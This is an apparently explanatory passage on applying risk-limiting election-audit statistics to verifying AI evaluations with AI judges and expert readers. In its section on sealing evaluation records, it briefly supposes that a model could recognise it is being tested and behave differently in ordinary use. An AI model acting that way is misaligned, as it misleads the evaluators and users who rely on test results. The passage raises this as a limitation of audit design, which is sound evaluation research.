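The manifest also determines how likely each ballot is to enter the sample, so a wrong batch size can mislead auditors even if every ballot is genuine. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits* gives an example with two batches, one of 49 ballots, all for the reported winner, and one of 51, all for the reported loser. If the manifest swaps the two sizes, auditors draw from the first batch 51 percent of the time. The reported winner then seems 2 points ahead instead of 2 points behind.

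The usual solution is to count every batch by hand, which the paper estimates would take nearly 14,000 hours for California's 16 million ballots. It proposes starting instead with estimates accurate to about 5 percent, which officials could get by weighing the ballots or measuring the stacks. Comparing these estimates with the voting system's counts rules out any error above about 10 percent in a batch.

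That is still too much error for a close contest, so the auditors draw batches at random, favouring larger ones, and count their ballots by hand. If every hand count is close to the voting system's figure, only a small share of the ballots can be in badly miscounted batches. The auditors set aside part of the risk limit in case this check misses a problem, and part of the margin for any remaining errors.

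For comparison audits, the paper estimates that auditors with a smaller margin have to compare more ballots but save far more time on counting.

| | California, 3% margin | Connecticut, 1% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots compared, exact manifest | 263 | 1,020 |
| Ballots compared, approximate manifest | 836 | 3,496 |
| Ballots counted for the exact manifest | 16 million | 1.7 million |
| Ballots counted for the approximate manifest | 21,000 | 73,000 |
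| Total time with the approximate manifest | 32 hours | 121 hours |

If the count for even one sampled batch is too far off, the audit can't confirm the outcome using the approximate manifest.

An AI evaluator will rarely need this method, because a computer can count 20,000 files immediately. It is harder to get a list that is independent of the system being checked. In another version of the two-batch example, the voting system omits four of the reported loser's 51 ballots. Its records then show the other candidate winning 49 to 47, even though every record is accurate. Auditors who draw only from those records will never see the missing four. An evaluator who samples from a log of completed comparisons has the same problem, so the experts should sample from a list of prompts that existed before the models ran.

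### Sealing an AI evaluation

These methods don't depend on paper, so an evaluator could follow the same order. Before running the models, the evaluator numbers the 20,000 prompts, publishes a hash of the list, and states the claim and the risk limit. The evaluator then saves both answers and the verdict for every prompt, along with the model versions and any failed attempts.

Next, the evaluator publishes a commitment to each full record. The evaluator also publishes the verdicts by prompt number, so that anyone can add them up. The commitments keep the prompts and answers secret, which helps if they contain private conversations or if the evaluator wants to reuse the test. After a public dice roll, the evaluator reveals the sampled records to the experts, who check them against the commitments before reading them.

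Every prompt on the list needs a result, even if something went wrong. Suppose A times out on 500 hard prompts that B answers well. If those pairs count for B, B wins 10,100 to 9,900. If the evaluator deletes them, A wins 9,900 to 9,600, and the experts would confirm A even if they read every remaining pair.

Counting timeouts, refusals and deleted runs against A removes this way of winning. This can be unfair to A when B caused the failure, so the evaluator might announce beforehand that a model loses any pair on which it times out or refuses. The experts would then automatically score a pair against A only if the log didn't show what happened. If the judge refused to give a verdict but both answers survive, the experts can still read the pair. The evaluator also needs a rule for reruns, such as always keeping the first result. Otherwise, the evaluator could repeat a comparison until A won.

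Sealing alone doesn't stop a developer from publishing only the best of ten results, because the developer could seal ten prompt lists and open only one. A public register would expose the other nine if developers had to record every sealed list in it.

A seal also can't show that a record was accurate when the evaluator made it. If A's developer replaced A's answers with better ones written by people, the experts would judge the replacements. It would be safer for someone other than the developer to run the models and keep the records.

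Once the records are sealed, later changes to a model can't affect them. Even if the developer updates A or the judge starts to prefer different answers, the experts still read the saved answers and compare their readings with the saved verdicts. If someone substituted a new answer, the record would no longer match its commitment. A also can't behave better only on the prompts that the experts will read, because nobody rolls the dice to choose those prompts until A has answered. A might still recognise that all 20,000 prompts belong to a test and behave differently in ordinary use.

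### Past items and future use

Even with every record sealed, the audit covers only the 20,000 pairs. That is enough in an election, where the set of ballots is fixed, but people usually evaluate AI models to find out how the models will perform on prompts that nobody has written yet.

Suppose experts confirm that A won, and a full count would have given it 52 percent. The next month, a fifth of users' prompts are of a new kind, on which A wins 40 percent of comparisons. If A still wins 52 percent of the rest, its overall share falls to 49.6 percent, and B is now the better model. The audit was right about the old pairs, but a company that relied on it to choose a model for the new month would choose the wrong one.

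To apply the result to future use, the evaluator has to assume that past and future prompts are independent random draws from the same pool, and that the models will respond to them as before. These assumptions imply *exchangeability*, which means that swapping past and future items would not change any of the probabilities.

If the assumption holds, the experts can test directly whether A is better on the whole pool. They read the pairs in random order, each at most once, and keep the gambler's bets at even money regardless of which pairs they have already read, because the pool doesn't run out. BRAVO then needs about as many readings as it does when the experts draw with replacement, and the chance of wrongly confirming A is still at most 5 percent. But this is not a risk-limiting audit, because even reading all 20,000 pairs would not settle which model is better on the pool.

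The assumption is often doubtful, because many evaluators write their own prompts or choose them from public tests, users change what they ask for, and developers update their models. Reading more of the old pairs can't correct for any of this.

An evaluator can avoid the assumption by auditing real use afterward. Suppose a company claims that its system failed on fewer than 1 percent of last month's tasks. It could seal the month's log, roll dice in public to select tasks at random, and have experts check them. As before, 299 straight passes would confirm the claim at a 5 percent risk limit. Users would get the guarantee a month late, but it would cover the tasks they had given the system.

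## When expert judgment is the standard of correctness

All these guarantees hold only if a full count would give the right answer. An audit can only make the reported result match the ballots, or the experts' readings. If those are wrong, even a statistically flawless audit can confirm a wrong outcome or overturn a right one.

### What makes a paper record trustworthy

*Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) calls a paper record trustworthy if a full and accurate hand count of it would show who really won. Appel and Stark want officials to establish this through a *compliance audit*, which examines how the paper was handled, not the votes on it.

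Officials account for every ballot, as Benaloh and colleagues recommend, and check that no polling place returned more ballots than voters signed for. They review the signature checks on postal ballots. Voters whose eligibility is in doubt cast provisional ballots, and officials check that the count included all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. They also compare the seals on the ballot boxes with the logs, review video of the storage room and look into complaints. Officials must count the physical paper for these checks because they are trying to verify the voting system's own figures.

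Stark (2024) reports that in Georgia's 2020 election, Fulton County included some ballots at least twice in its original count and some at least three times in the machine recount. The published totals of the hand count also left out some batches that auditors had counted. Stark concludes that the two machine counts and the audit were not good evidence of who won. This does not mean that the wrong candidate won.

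### Ballots printed by a machine

Storing paper ballots securely doesn't help if they were printed wrong. A ballot-marking device is a computer, usually with a touchscreen, that prints a ballot showing the voter's choices. If someone has tampered with its software, it can show one candidate on the screen and print another. Even a perfect hand count would then include the wrong votes.

Voters can read the printout before they cast it, but many don't. Appel and Stark cite a study of a 2018 election in Tennessee in which 47 percent of voters never looked at their printed ballots, and the rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, though the ballot had 18 contests. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues altered real voting machines to print one wrong vote on each ballot, then had 241 people vote on them. About 7 percent noticed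 the error.

Suppose a hacked machine changes 5 percent of the votes in a contest, and 7 percent of the affected voters notice and ask for a new ballot. That leaves 4.65 percent of the votes changed. If all those votes move from one candidate to the other, the margin shifts by 9.3 points. About one voter in 285 complains, and officials can't tell whether the machine or the voter made the mistake. Appel and Stark doubt that many officials would cancel an election on that evidence.

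Stark therefore argues that auditing these printouts cannot limit the risk of a wrong winner, unless "correct" simply means whatever the paper shows.

*On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) defends the machines because some voters can't mark paper by hand and because the machines prevent stray marks and votes for too many candidates. In experiments at Rice University, between a third and a half of participants noticed when a machine's summary screen showed the wrong choices. Wallach proposes that auditors cast test votes on the machines throughout election day and then discard the printouts. One altered printout is proof of a serious problem, and if a machine alters 1 percent of ballots at random, 300 tests have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

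That calculation assumes that the machine is as likely to alter a test vote as a real one. Stark and Xie (2019), in *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes*, point out that malicious software could be written to act only at certain times of day, or only for voters who use particular settings. Even on optimistic assumptions, they count about six million combinations of such conditions. To design tests that reliably caught changes to 5 percent of votes, officials would have to observe over a million voters in each jurisdiction in minute detail, but half of US counties had a turnout below 3,000 in 2018. If a test did find altered votes, the only remedy would be a new election, because nobody could reconstruct the real votes.

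Stark and Xie's argument about determined attackers seems stronger than Wallach's, although Wallach's tests would catch cruder faults. Both sides are looking for a safeguard outside the risk-limiting audit, because an audit of the paper can't detect votes the machine printed wrongly.

People are much better at checking when they have to. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum 2022) describes an experiment that required participants to look for changes in their printed ballots. They made four errors in 1,440 contests. An expert who has to judge a pair of answers from scratch will probably also do better than one who only has to approve a verdict already on the screen.

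### How accurate are hand counts?

People make mistakes even when they count trustworthy paper ballots. In an experiment at Rice, teams who read out the votes and marked them on tally sheets had error rates of 0.5 to 1 percent, while teams who sorted the ballots into piles had rates of up to 2 percent. Michael Byrne, one of the researchers, points out in Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012) that some recent elections had been close enough for such errors to matter.

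Error rates for hand counts in real elections vary widely. NTFEC (2023), a US task force on election crises, cites a 2011 recount in which the original hand counts were off by 0.28 percent and the machine counts by 0.15 percent. It also reports that the clerk of Nye County, Nevada, estimated an error rate of 25 percent on the first day of a hand count in 2022. The Columbian describes a study in New Hampshire that found poll workers' hand counts were off by 8 percent.

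Many of these errors probably come from tired people adding up long lists, which is a different task from reading one ballot. Verified Voting (2023), a group that promotes secure elections, considers hand counts in audits less prone to error than those on election night, because auditors have fewer votes to count and more time. When Minnesota recounted its 2008 Senate race by hand, the scanners' totals matched the recount to within 0.01 percent. Only about one vote in 10,000 was too ambiguous for the state board to interpret.

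AI evaluators can avoid addition errors by using software to total the experts' judgments, but they still have difficulty with the judgments themselves. Wu and colleagues' judges disagreed on more than 20 percent of pairs of book summaries, a rate about 2,000 times that of uninterpretable votes in Minnesota.

### When the experts are wrong

Some AI evaluations are almost as clear-cut as an election. If every prompt asks for a calculation or a program that experts can test, careful experts will nearly always agree and be right, so the risk limit means the same as it does for ballots.

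For other tasks, an evaluator could use the solution Stark mentions and define the better answer as the one the experts prefer. A full count is then correct by definition. But this changes the claim from "A is better" to "these experts prefer A", and many readers will want to know whether A is better.

Suppose A really is better on 10,400 of the 20,000 pairs, as the AI judge reported, but B writes in a more confident style that impresses experts. If the experts wrongly give B 401 of A's pairs, just over 2 percent of the total, and make no other mistakes, a full count shows B winning by 10,001 to 9,999. At a 5 percent risk limit, the audit then has at least a 95 percent chance of reaching that full count and replacing the right winner with the wrong one.

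Random errors do much less harm. If each reading has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, regardless of which answer is better, A's expected share falls from 52 percent to 51.6 percent. The experts would need about 5,850 readings on average to confirm A by polling, instead of 3,740, but a full count would almost certainly still show A ahead. Random errors pose a real risk of reversing a full count only when the contest is very close. If A's true lead were 40 pairs, a full count with this error rate would show B ahead about 35 percent of the time.

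The experts may also make the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose B is really better on 10,100 pairs, and the judge wrongly gave 500 of those to A. The result of a full count depends on how many of these errors the experts catch.

| Share of the judge's 500 errors that experts catch | Full count, A to B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9,900 to 10,100 |
| 80% | 10,000 to 10,000 |
| 60% | 10,100 to 9,900 |
| 0% | 10,400 to 9,600 |

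In the last row, the experts agree with every verdict, so a comparison audit would confirm A after 149 readings. The judge would look excellent and the audit easy, but the chance of confirming the wrong winner would be 100 percent.

Shi and colleagues' raters were right on only 36.2 percent of the items that the AI model got wrong, and on 21.8 percent when they had the model's help. Those tasks were different, but the rates show how serious the problem could be. If experts caught the judge's errors at the higher rate and made none of their own, the judge would have to wrongly favour A in at least 1,105 pairs before a full count stopped showing A ahead. At the lower rate, the minimum would be 1,835 pairs, about 9 percent of the total.

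Evaluators can reduce this risk with little effort by hiding the judge's verdict and the models' names until the expert has decided. A comparison audit still works just as well, because software can compare the two verdicts afterwards. But hiding the verdict doesn't help when the answer itself is misleading. A fluent false claim can fool the judge and the expert separately, so the expert has to check the claim against independent evidence, such as a source or a test of the code.

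### When there is no single right answer

Experts can also disagree without anyone being wrong. One may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one, and the prompt may not settle which is better.

An audit can use expert preferences as its standard if the evaluator first says whose preferences count. Suppose the evaluator names a pool of 50 experts and claims that the share who prefer A, averaged over all the pairs, is more than half. If 30 of the 50 prefer A on one pair, the share for that pair is 0.6. Instead of collecting all 50 opinions on every sampled pair, the auditors can draw a pair and an expert at random each time, with replacement, and score that expert's preference 1 for A and 0 for B. If the claim is false, these scores average one half or less, so the gambler's bets are still fair and the 5 percent limit holds. This follows from the election methods, but it is not an established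 audit procedure.

The full count takes much more work, though. To find the exact average, all 50 experts would have to read all 20,000 pairs, which is a million readings. An evaluator could instead name a panel of three and settle each pair by majority vote, which takes 60,000 readings.

These two rules can give different winners. Suppose three of five experts prefer A in 52 percent of pairs, and all five prefer B in the rest. A wins most of the pairs, but 69 percent of individual opinions favour B. The evaluator therefore has to choose the rule before the audit.

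### Correcting for known errors

If an evaluator knows how often experts err, some of the damage is reversible. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work this out for experts who mark answers right or wrong. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, *s* the share of right answers that experts accept, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they accept. The share they accept overall is

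*r* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ), so θ = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If experts accept 95 percent of right answers (*s*) and 10 percent of wrong ones (*f*), a model that is right 80 percent of the time appears to be right 78 percent of the time. Correcting for the experts' error rates recovers the 80 percent, but it multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(*s* − *f*)², or 1.38 here.

To measure *s* and *f*, the evaluator needs some answers that a more reliable process has already judged correct or incorrect. Reading more of the ordinary sample can't remove the uncertainty in these measurements. If the experts' error rates are unknown and each answer is read only once, the evaluator generally can't recover the true accuracy without further assumptions.

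Choi and colleagues derived this correction but did not test it on people. In their experiments, known answers to multiple-choice questions stood in for perfect human checks. They used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which includes images. GPT-5.5 answered 80.54 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. The researchers grouped its answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated checks of 200 answers. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each group's share of the sample was proportional to its size, and 4.56 points when every group got an equal share.

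They also tested whether people could save work by measuring an AI judge's error rates and correcting its verdicts. Eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairings on each test. Using a judge reduced the number of human checks in only six pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84 percent of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as examining the answers directly. These comparisons understate the human work needed to use a judge, because they leave out finding enough right and wrong answers to test it on.

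For an audit, a limit on the experts' error is more useful than an estimate of it. Suppose separate tests show that the experts' mistakes favour either model by at most 1 percent of pairs overall. The auditors can then test whether the experts' readings average more than 0.51 instead of 0.5. If they do, A won even after allowing for the largest possible error. A comparison audit with no mismatches would need 299 readings instead of 149, and a polling audit would need about 15,000 instead of 3,740. A full count would settle the contest only if one model led by more than 400 pairs.

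Such a limit is hard to establish. An evaluator could mix in pairs where one answer contains a planted error and see how often the experts miss it, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a real one. Stark and Xie similarly point out that when a test of voting machines finds no problem, there could still be one large enough to change the winner.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to calculate a plausible range for each of the AI judge's error rates, then estimates the evaluated model's failure rate using only values inside those ranges. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, and by up to about 30 percent when the method treated answers separately according to the judge's confidence. But the method allows some bias in order to reduce noise, so it doesn't provide a risk limit.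 It also treats the human labels as correct, so if the experts share the judge's mistakes, the ranges will make the judge look better than it is.

### Recording doubt

Hand-marked ballots sometimes carry a faint line or a half-filled oval. A scanner normally has to pick one interpretation, and the auditors may pick another. Fuller, Pai and Russell (2024), in *The Decisive Power of Indecision*, let the scanner's record list every reasonable interpretation or give each one a probability. Doubtful marks then cause fewer mismatches, and the public can tell these marks apart from real faults. When the record includes probabilities, the audit samples over 10 percent fewer ballots at a 1 percent margin.

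When the record lists only the possible interpretations of a ballot, the auditors calculate the reported margin by giving every doubtful ballot the interpretation least favorable to the winner. This penalizes a system that labels every ballot doubtful, because each additional doubtful ballot shrinks the margin that the audit has to confirm.

It also limits the method's use for AI judgments. In the running example, A wins under every interpretation only if fewer than 400 of its 10,400 pairs are doubtful. If doubt is equally common among B's pairs, less than 4 percent of all pairs can be doubtful. Fuller and colleagues use a rate of 0.5 percent for ballots, but experts will probably find far more than 4 percent of open-ended answers debatable. The evaluator could instead assign each pair a probability, which would fit better, or count doubtful pairs as ties and claim only that A won more of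 the clear ones.

### Letting the losing side object

Fuller and colleagues also propose an audit for a losing candidate who isn't satisfied with a 1-in-20 risk. The candidate's representatives inspect the ballots under supervision and file their own record of every vote. If the two records show different winners, they must contradict each other on at least one ballot. Officials read such a ballot and reject the record that misreports it.

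In practice, officials would read several disputed ballots so that one mistake doesn't decide the election. The number they need to read doesn't depend on the margin, and the risk falls exponentially as they read more. The method assumes that the same candidate wins however officials read the doubtful marks, and that the winner's side files an accurate record. It also favours candidates who can afford to inspect every ballot.

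The developer of B could challenge A's win in the same way. Suppose it files a record that differs from the judge's only by giving B 500 pairs that the judge gave A, which would make B the winner by 10,100 to 9,900. The experts have to settle only those 500 pairs. If the other verdicts stand, A keeps its win as long as it deserves more than 100 of the 500. If A deserved 100 or fewer, experts who read two of the 500 pairs at random would favour A in both at most 4 percent of the time. The experts could read all 500 in about 83 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for the full 20,000.

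Nobody has to trust the developer's record, so the developer could use its own AI judge to produce it. B's developer has a strong motive to look for wins that the first judge missed, so this is a promising way to find errors that experts might otherwise overlook. But the disputed pairs will tend to be the hardest ones. If the experts misread those, or side with whichever developer argues better, the contest will produce a wrong winner after the experts have done very little reading.

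### Help from machines that nobody trusts

*Scan, Shuffle, Rescan*, by Jones, Park and colleagues, describes how a second scanner can reduce the work of auditing close elections without requiring trust in either scanner. Officials scan the ballots, print a coded label on each, shuffle them and scan them again. The labels let officials match the two sets of records, but the second scanner can't use them to work out the original order.

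Even two scanners programmed to cheat together will almost certainly produce mismatches if they misreport only some of a candidate's ballots, because the second can't identify which ballots the first misreported. Misreporting all of the candidate's ballots would avoid mismatches, but reading a few ballots by hand would very probably reveal it. In the simplest version, with two candidates and perfect scanning, people need to inspect only five ballots for a 5 percent risk limit if the margin is above 100 votes. Any mismatch leads to a full count.

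This works only if a scanner can't recognise an individual ballot among others for the same candidate. Jones and colleagues don't think this is true of modern scanners, which may detect paper fibres or stray marks, and they advise against relying on the method in the near term.

For AI judges the assumption fails completely, because every pair of answers has its own text. Two judges trained on similar data may also both prefer the same fluent but wrong answers. Suppose two judges agree on all 20,000 pairs but both wrongly choose answer A in the same 500. Expert readings of five randomly chosen pairs would miss all 500 errors 88 percent of the time. Shuffling can still expose simpler faults, such as a tendency to choose whichever answer comes first.

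Machines can safely help with work that people can check. A method from Stark (2022), separate from ALPHA, lets officials use untrusted equipment to fetch the sampled ballots, and the risk limit holds even if the equipment doesn't work correctly. An AI assistant could similarly help an expert by finding a passage in a long source or suggesting an input that makes a program crash, because the expert can read the passage or run the program on that input.

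Letting the assistant replace what the expert is supposed to read is riskier. Some vendors suggest auditing digital images of ballots to avoid handling the paper, but Appel and Stark point out that auditors would then also have to check the images against the paper. That takes at least as many paper ballots as an audit without the images. An expert who reads an AI's summary of a long answer has the same problem, because someone has to compare enough summaries with the full answers to show that errors in the summaries didn't change the winner.

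## The same statistics in financial audits and tests of AI judges

Company accounts also contain many records that are slow for people to check. To verify the revenue from one sale, an auditor may have to trace it through receipts, contracts and delivery notes. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) adapted the election methods to this work in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, with funding from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers.

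### Following the money

Ballots count equally, but transactions don't. Let *f*ᵢ be the misstated fraction of transaction *i*, so that a reported sale of $1,000 that really brought in $800 has an *f*ᵢ of 0.2. Let πᵢ be the transaction's share of all the reported money. The auditors want to estimate

*m* = the sum of πᵢ*f*ᵢ over all transactions,

which is the misstated share of the money. In Shekhar and colleagues' definition, a risk-limiting financial audit produces a range no wider than a chosen ε that has at least a 1 − δ chance of containing *m*.

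Suppose a company reports $10 million from 1,000 sales, one for $1 million and 999 for about $9,000 each. If the large sale never happened, a tenth of the money doesn't exist, but a uniform sample of 59 sales has only a 6 percent chance of including that sale. If the auditors instead draw 59 times with replacement, giving each sale a chance proportional to its reported value, they have a 99.8 percent chance of finding it.

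With this kind of draw, the chance of drawing a misstated transaction is at least *m*. If *m* were 5 percent or more, the chance of 59 clean draws would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. Auditors who wanted certainty could examine the largest sales first, until the rest held no more than 5 percent of the money, but here that would take 945 of the 1,000.

Shekhar and colleagues draw each transaction at most once and use the betting test for ranges described earlier. A transaction that had a chance *q* of selection enters the test as *f*π/*q*, which corrects for the unequal chances. The auditors also know with certainty that *m* is at least the misstatement already found and at most that amount plus all the unexamined money. In simulations with ε and δ both at 5 percent, auditors who gave every transaction an equal chance and ignored these limits had to examine every transaction,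 while drawing by value took much less work.

An AI system that reads the documents may be able to predict each misstated fraction. If the auditors know that its predictions are always within, say, 10 percent of the truth, they can draw transactions in proportion to value times predicted misstatement. They rarely know that, so the method has a safer option. When the prediction for a drawn transaction is above the average expected for a draw, its actual misstatement is probably higher too, so the test adjusts the observation downward. The test estimates the size of this adjustment from the transactions already examined. If the predictions are useless, the adjustment shrinks towards zero.

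Shekhar and colleagues tried this on data from 21,616 house sales, with invented misstatements. The predictions reduced the number of examinations, and they helped more when their correlation with the truth was 0.82 than when it was 0.71. But the researchers used the same kind of machine-learning model to create the misstatements and to predict them, so predictions would probably help less with real accounts.

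A narrow range can still leave auditors unable to approve or reject the accounts. If they can tolerate 5 percent misstatement, a range of 3 to 8 percent meets the definition with ε at 5 percent but includes both acceptable and unacceptable levels. An appendix to the paper therefore sketches a test of the claim that *m* is at most ε. The test's stated aim is the same as in an election audit, but the printed rule stops early only when the whole range lies above ε, and then rejects the claim. Because the range can miss the true value, this rule sometimes rejects a true claim, which an election audit never does.

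Reversing the rule would give a risk-limiting audit. The auditors would stop early and confirm only once the whole range was at or below ε. Otherwise, they would examine every transaction.

### Seats from a census

*New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (Karov and Naor, 2023) applies the method to a population count. Countries such as Germany, Denmark and the United States divide seats in parliament among regions according to a census. Many countries also run an independent survey of randomly chosen households to estimate how many people the census missed or counted twice. Karov and Naor compare the two counts for each surveyed household, much as a comparison audit compares a hand reading of a ballot with the machine's, and test the result with a version of ALPHA.

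The audit checks who gets the seats, and the exact population doesn't matter. Suppose region X has five seats and region Y has three, under a rule that divides each region's population by 1, 2, 3 and so on and gives the seats to the largest results. X deserves its fifth seat ahead of Y's claim to a fourth if

(population of X)/5 > (population of Y)/4.

This is the same as saying that four times X's population minus five times Y's is above zero. The difference is a weighted sum, so auditors can turn it into an assorter if they can put an upper bound on the number of people in one household.

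The survey covers only a small share of households, and a full count would mean another census. The method therefore reports the risk limit at which officials could approve the allocation. If they want a limit of 5 percent but the survey supports only 12 percent, the allocation remains unconfirmed. To make this a risk-limiting audit, the government would have to promise to recount the whole population in such cases, which seems unlikely.

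### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects an AI judge's average verdict with a small human sample. In the running example, the judge's verdicts put A's share at 52 percent. Suppose experts read 500 random pairs and find that the judge wrongly chose A in 25 and B in 15. The correction is (15 − 25)/500, or −2 percentage points, so the estimate of A's share is 50 percent. The usual 95 percent range runs from about 47.5 to 52.5 percent. Without the judge's verdicts, 500 readings would leave a margin of error of 4.4 points instead of 2.5.

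The correction in prediction-powered inference is the average overstatement with its sign reversed, so the method uses the same information as a comparison audit. But the usual range relies on an approximation that improves with the sample size, and the range is valid only if the evaluator fixes that size in advance. The method also has no rule for what to do when the range includes 50 percent.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) removes the first two limitations with a method called AAELI. Items arrive one at a time, several inexpensive AI judges score each one, and a computer randomly selects some for a person to label. An item's chance of selection is higher when earlier labels suggest that the person's answer will be hard to predict, but it is never zero.

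The unequal chances don't bias the estimate. Let *p* be the prediction for an item, *c* the chance of asking a person, and *y* the person's label. In simplified form, the item counts as

*p* + (*y* − *p*)/*c* if a person labels it, and *p* if nobody does.

Suppose *p* is 0.7, *c* is 0.2 and the person would give a label of 1. The item counts as 2.2 a fifth of the time and 0.7 otherwise, which averages exactly 1. A bad prediction makes these values vary more, but their average is still the human label. AAELI uses the values in a betting test, so the evaluator can stop at any time and the error bound is exact. The bound also held in simulations where the judges were biased and in simulations where they all failed on the same 8 percent of items.

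Gao and colleagues used AAELI to measure how often the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The true rate was about 62 percent. To get a range 10 points wide, AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. On a set of news headlines, it needed 616 labels, compared with 742, to estimate the share of misinformation with the same precision.

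In one simulation, sending people the items on which the AI judges disagreed, as many evaluators would, took markedly more labels than choosing items with equal chances. AAELI's own rule took about 10 percent fewer labels than choosing with equal chances did. Judges may disagree about an item even when people's answers are easy to predict, and may agree about one on which people are divided.

A range 10 points wide around 62 percent is enough to show that the judge agrees with people more than half the time. The running example needs a narrower range, because one centred on 52 percent excludes a tie only if it is less than 4 points wide. On Chatbot Arena, AAELI needed about 1,970 labels to narrow the range to 7 points, and no rival did so within about 2,000 labels.

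### Places on a leaderboard

Leaderboards often have too few human votes to support their rankings. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. This November 2026 paper introduces PP-Rank, which adds an AI judge's predictions to the human votes and can certify that a model is among the top *k*.

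PP-Rank calculates a range for the difference between every two models' Bradley–Terry scores, wide enough that all the ranges should contain the true differences at once with a chosen probability. Suppose there are ten models, and the ranges show that model M beats seven of its nine rivals. M's worst possible rank is then 10 − 7 = 3, so PP-Rank certifies it as one of the top three. Models it can't certify as in or out of the top three stay undecided.

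Like AAELI, PP-Rank corrects for unequal chances of selection, because leaderboard operators often show people the closest contenders more than other models. An earlier prediction-powered method lacked this correction. In simulations where the operator concentrated on the leading models, there was at least one pair of models for which that method's nominal 90 percent ranges almost never contained the true value.

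The researchers tested PP-Rank on ten models, with another AI model standing in for the human voters. Each trial had 10,000 of these votes and another 30,000 prompts with only the judge's predictions. When the votes were spread evenly and the judge's predictions weren't used, 38 percent of trials correctly certified the best model and excluded the other nine. Concentrating votes on the models that could still be the best raised this to 52 percent, and adding the judge's predictions raised it to 74 percent.

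PP-Rank's guarantee is approximate. In one set of tests, ranges that should have contained the true difference 90 percent of the time did so only 87 or 88 percent of the time for the worst pair of models. The operator also has to choose in advance when to evaluate. The paper cites a ranking method by Gu and colleagues that allows stopping at any time but uses only human votes.

### Did the system change, or the judge?

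Companies often use an AI judge to monitor a live product. If the average score falls, the product may have become worse, or the judge's developer may have updated the judge without telling anyone. *Who Drifted*, from June 2026, distinguishes these causes with a fixed set of *anchors*, items that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals. Because the items and their human labels never change, only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between its scores and those labels.

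One group of gamblers bets that this gap has changed, and another bets that the product has become worse. If only the second group reaches its target, the method attributes the result to the product. If the first group also reaches its target, either before the second or within a set period after it, the method attributes the result to the judge, because a changed judge makes the product scores unreliable.

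In the main tests, the judge scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. The method detected a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. By design, the chance of the anchors ever raising a false alarm was at most 10 percent. When nothing had changed, an ordinary test repeated after each new score raised false alarms in 75 percent of runs on the first dataset.

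But this bound doesn't cover missed changes. With only 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the method missed the same change of judge in 56 of 60 runs on each dataset. A risk-limiting audit would limit this kind of error instead.

### Stopping when the estimates settle

*AURA* aims to correct a judge's individual verdicts. It starts with a small set of comparisons that people have checked and estimates, for every other comparison, the probability that a person would agree with the judge. It then trains a model on the current estimates, spreads evidence from trusted comparisons to similar ones, and asks people about some of the comparisons that remain uncertain. It repeats these steps until the estimates, the corrected verdicts and the number of human checks have all stopped changing much.

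This can work well with few human checks. On 8,884 coding comparisons judged by a small Qwen model, AURA raised accuracy from 53.7 to 77.7 percent with about 279 checks. The best of four simpler methods reached 59.2 percent with 1,777 checks. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, accuracy rose much less, from 63.9 to 67.2 percent.

The stopping rule is very different from an audit's. The main theorem proves that the estimates eventually settle, but it doesn't limit the chance that they settle on the wrong answer. It already assumes that the changes shrink from round to round, apart from errors with a finite total. If the trusted comparisons are misleading, the estimates could settle and still favour the wrong model.

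### What each method would need

The table compares these methods with a risk-limiting audit.

| Method | Confirms an outcome or estimates an average? | Error bound | Can sampling stop at any time? | If the evidence is not strong enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-limiting audit | Confirms an outcome | Exact | Yes, if a full count follows an inconclusive sample | Full count |
| Financial audit | Estimates the misstated share | Exact | Yes | Auditors continue, if necessary through every transaction |
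| Census audit | Confirms an allocation of seats | Based on ALPHA's exact test | It normally uses one completed survey | Officials learn what risk limit the survey supports |
| Prediction-powered inference, usual form | Estimates an average | Approximate | No | The range stays wide |
| AAELI | Estimates an average | Exact | Yes | People label more items while the budget lasts |
| PP-Rank | Confirms ranks | Approximate | No | Some ranks stay undecided |
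| Drift test | Neither, since it raises alarms | Exact for false alarms from the anchors | Yes | Monitoring continues |
| AURA | Neither, since it corrects verdicts | None from its convergence theorem | It stops when its estimates are stable | No confirmation step |

AAELI seems the easiest to convert for an AI evaluation. It assumes items come independently from an unchanging source, which is true if a computer draws them with replacement from a fixed set, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The evaluator would state a claim beforehand, such as "the judge agrees with people on more than 60 percent of these items", and confirm it once the whole range was above 60 percent. If the range never rose that high, people would have to label every item, including those the computer had skipped. AAELI also assumes the human labels are correct, as an audit does.

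Prediction-powered inference in its usual form needs the same claim and the same full count, and a betting test instead of its approximate confidence interval. PP-Rank also needs an exact test, which would be easier if it used average win rates instead of Bradley–Terry scores. A full count would still require 450,000 readings for ten models, which form 45 pairs, on 10,000 prompts. At ten minutes each, those readings would take 75,000 hours.

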